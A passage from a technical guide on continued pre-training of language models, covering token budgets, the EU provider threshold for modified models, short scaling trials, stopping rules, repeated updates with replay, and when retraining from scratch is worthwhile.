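The trillion-token runs are a poor guide for an outside team. Their developers had the original corpus and could start from an early checkpoint, and in effect they were extending pre-training with a different data mix. A team adapting a finished model normally has neither advantage, and its budget is closer to those at the bottom of the table or in the language projects, most of which used 0.6 to 34 billion tokens.

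The share of the original compute also matters legally in the European Union. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion tokens, including replay. The company's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

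### Short trials and when to stop

Trials should show which settings work on this checkpoint and how much each doubling of the tokens improves the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's team used a smaller model for the second purpose. They continued the pre-training of Qwen3-Coder-30B at three compute levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, then gave each version the same brief instruction training and the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three points on one model are weak evidence, but the design is worth copying because it relates loss, which takes little compute to measure, to performance after reinforcement learning. In the main run on Kimi K2.5, the loss on the company's own code fell "log-linearly", with no sign of a plateau.

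Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-weight model runs trials of 2.5, 5 and 10 billion tokens at 25 percent replay, and the loss on new text ends at 1.92, 1.88 and 1.84 nats. Each doubling of the tokens lowers the loss by 0.04 nats. The full budget of 133 billion tokens is 3.7 doublings beyond the largest trial, so the predicted loss is about 1.69 nats. The three trials together use 13 percent as many tokens as the main run.

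The same trials indicate when to stop. If each doubling lowers the new loss by 0.04 nats and raises the old loss by 0.01, the weighted sum improves by

$$(1-\lambda)\times 0.04 - \lambda \times 0.01$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the improvement is 0.015 nats, and the last doubling, from 67 to 133 billion tokens, takes 1,800 processor-hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the product. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the improvement is zero, and the developer should stop or raise the replay share, even if compute is cheap.

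A straight line extrapolated from short runs on a logarithmic scale will miss a plateau like the one in the web updates, so the developer should also check the target tests at several checkpoints of the main run. Short trials can also miss forgetting that builds up over many updates, as they did for Li and colleagues. If two settings tie in a trial, the lower learning rate or the higher replay share is safer for the long run.

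Each trial should run its full learning rate schedule, including the final decay, because a loss measured while the learning rate is still high is a poor predictor of the final loss. Stopping the main run before the decay finishes also loses some of the benefit of training. A developer who wants to be able to stop early can use an infinite schedule instead.

Mify-Coder's developers chose their mixture in trials of 50 billion tokens, settling on about three-quarters code and 10 to 15 percent general text. They then scaled up to 200 billion tokens and saw no degradation. This supports choosing the mixture in small trials, but it doesn't show whether the other 150 billion tokens were worth training on.

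### Many small updates or one large one

Splitting a fixed amount of new text into several updates doesn't change the number of tokens, so the choice depends on how fresh the model must be and how much it forgets along the way. Öncel's group compared its three half-year updates of Llama-3.2-3B with a single update on the same text. The scores are macro-F1 on the news questions:

| Events from | Before updating | One update | Three updates |
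|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.535 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.505 | 0.554 | 0.545 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.591 | 0.589 |

The single update did slightly better in every row, but the gap was smaller than the typical difference between repeated runs. Splitting the training into three small updates worked about as well and gives users a current model sooner. However, Li's models clearly forgot the older web over 113 monthly updates without replay.

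A developer can also avoid accumulating forgetting across updates by returning to the original checkpoint each time and training on everything published since its cutoff, but this uses more tokens. With 2 billion new tokens every half year, ten updates in a chain, each starting from the previous one, use 20 billion tokens, while ten fresh starts use 2 + 4 + … + 20, or 110 billion. For a model first trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is under 1 percent of the original run, so fresh starts are an easy choice for small web updates. With 100 billion new tokens each time, ten fresh starts would use 5.5 trillion, more than a third of the original run, and a chain with replay of old data looks better.

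### When to retrain instead

Cost alone almost never favours retraining from scratch, so the reason to do it has to be quality. The 133-billion-token update could be repeated 112 times and still use fewer tokens than the original 15 trillion.

In the results from Ibrahim's group, the continued model with 10 billion weights had a loss 0.07 nats higher than the retrained model on old text and 0.02 nats lower on new text. If old text has weight $\lambda$ and new text has weight $1-\lambda$, the weighted losses are equal when $0.07\,\lambda = 0.02\,(1-\lambda)$, which gives $\lambda = 0.22$. A developer who gives old text more weight than that would prefer the retrained model if compute didn't matter. For the German update of the small model, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.09 nats, so the losses are equal at $\lambda = 0.56$. The case for retraining is therefore stronger when the new text resembles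 the old, because the continued model then gains little on new text to offset its forgetting. The developer still has to decide whether a gap of a few hundredths of a nat justifies repeating the whole original run.

A developer who updates a model repeatedly should measure its loss on old text against the original checkpoint after every update. Comparing each model only with its predecessor misses a slow decline. If every update adds 0.01 nats and the limit is 0.05, the model reaches the limit after five updates. Before paying to train a new model, it makes sense to try restarting from the original checkpoint with more replay, which costs a small fraction as much. Li's best chain of updates still matched the retrained models on older months after 113 updates, so a developer who has the old corpus may never need to retrain because of forgetting alone.

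Other reasons to retrain are harder to avoid. A small, heavily trained model may have no capacity left to learn from new data. A developer may also want a larger model or a different design, which updating the old weights can't provide.

Outside teams usually can't retrain, but they can switch to a newer open model and repeat the update on it. In the African-language experiments, the starting model's general ability mattered more than its earlier knowledge of the languages, which favours switching whenever a clearly stronger checkpoint appears. The team can reuse the new text, the replay sample and the tests, but has to run the learning-rate trials again.
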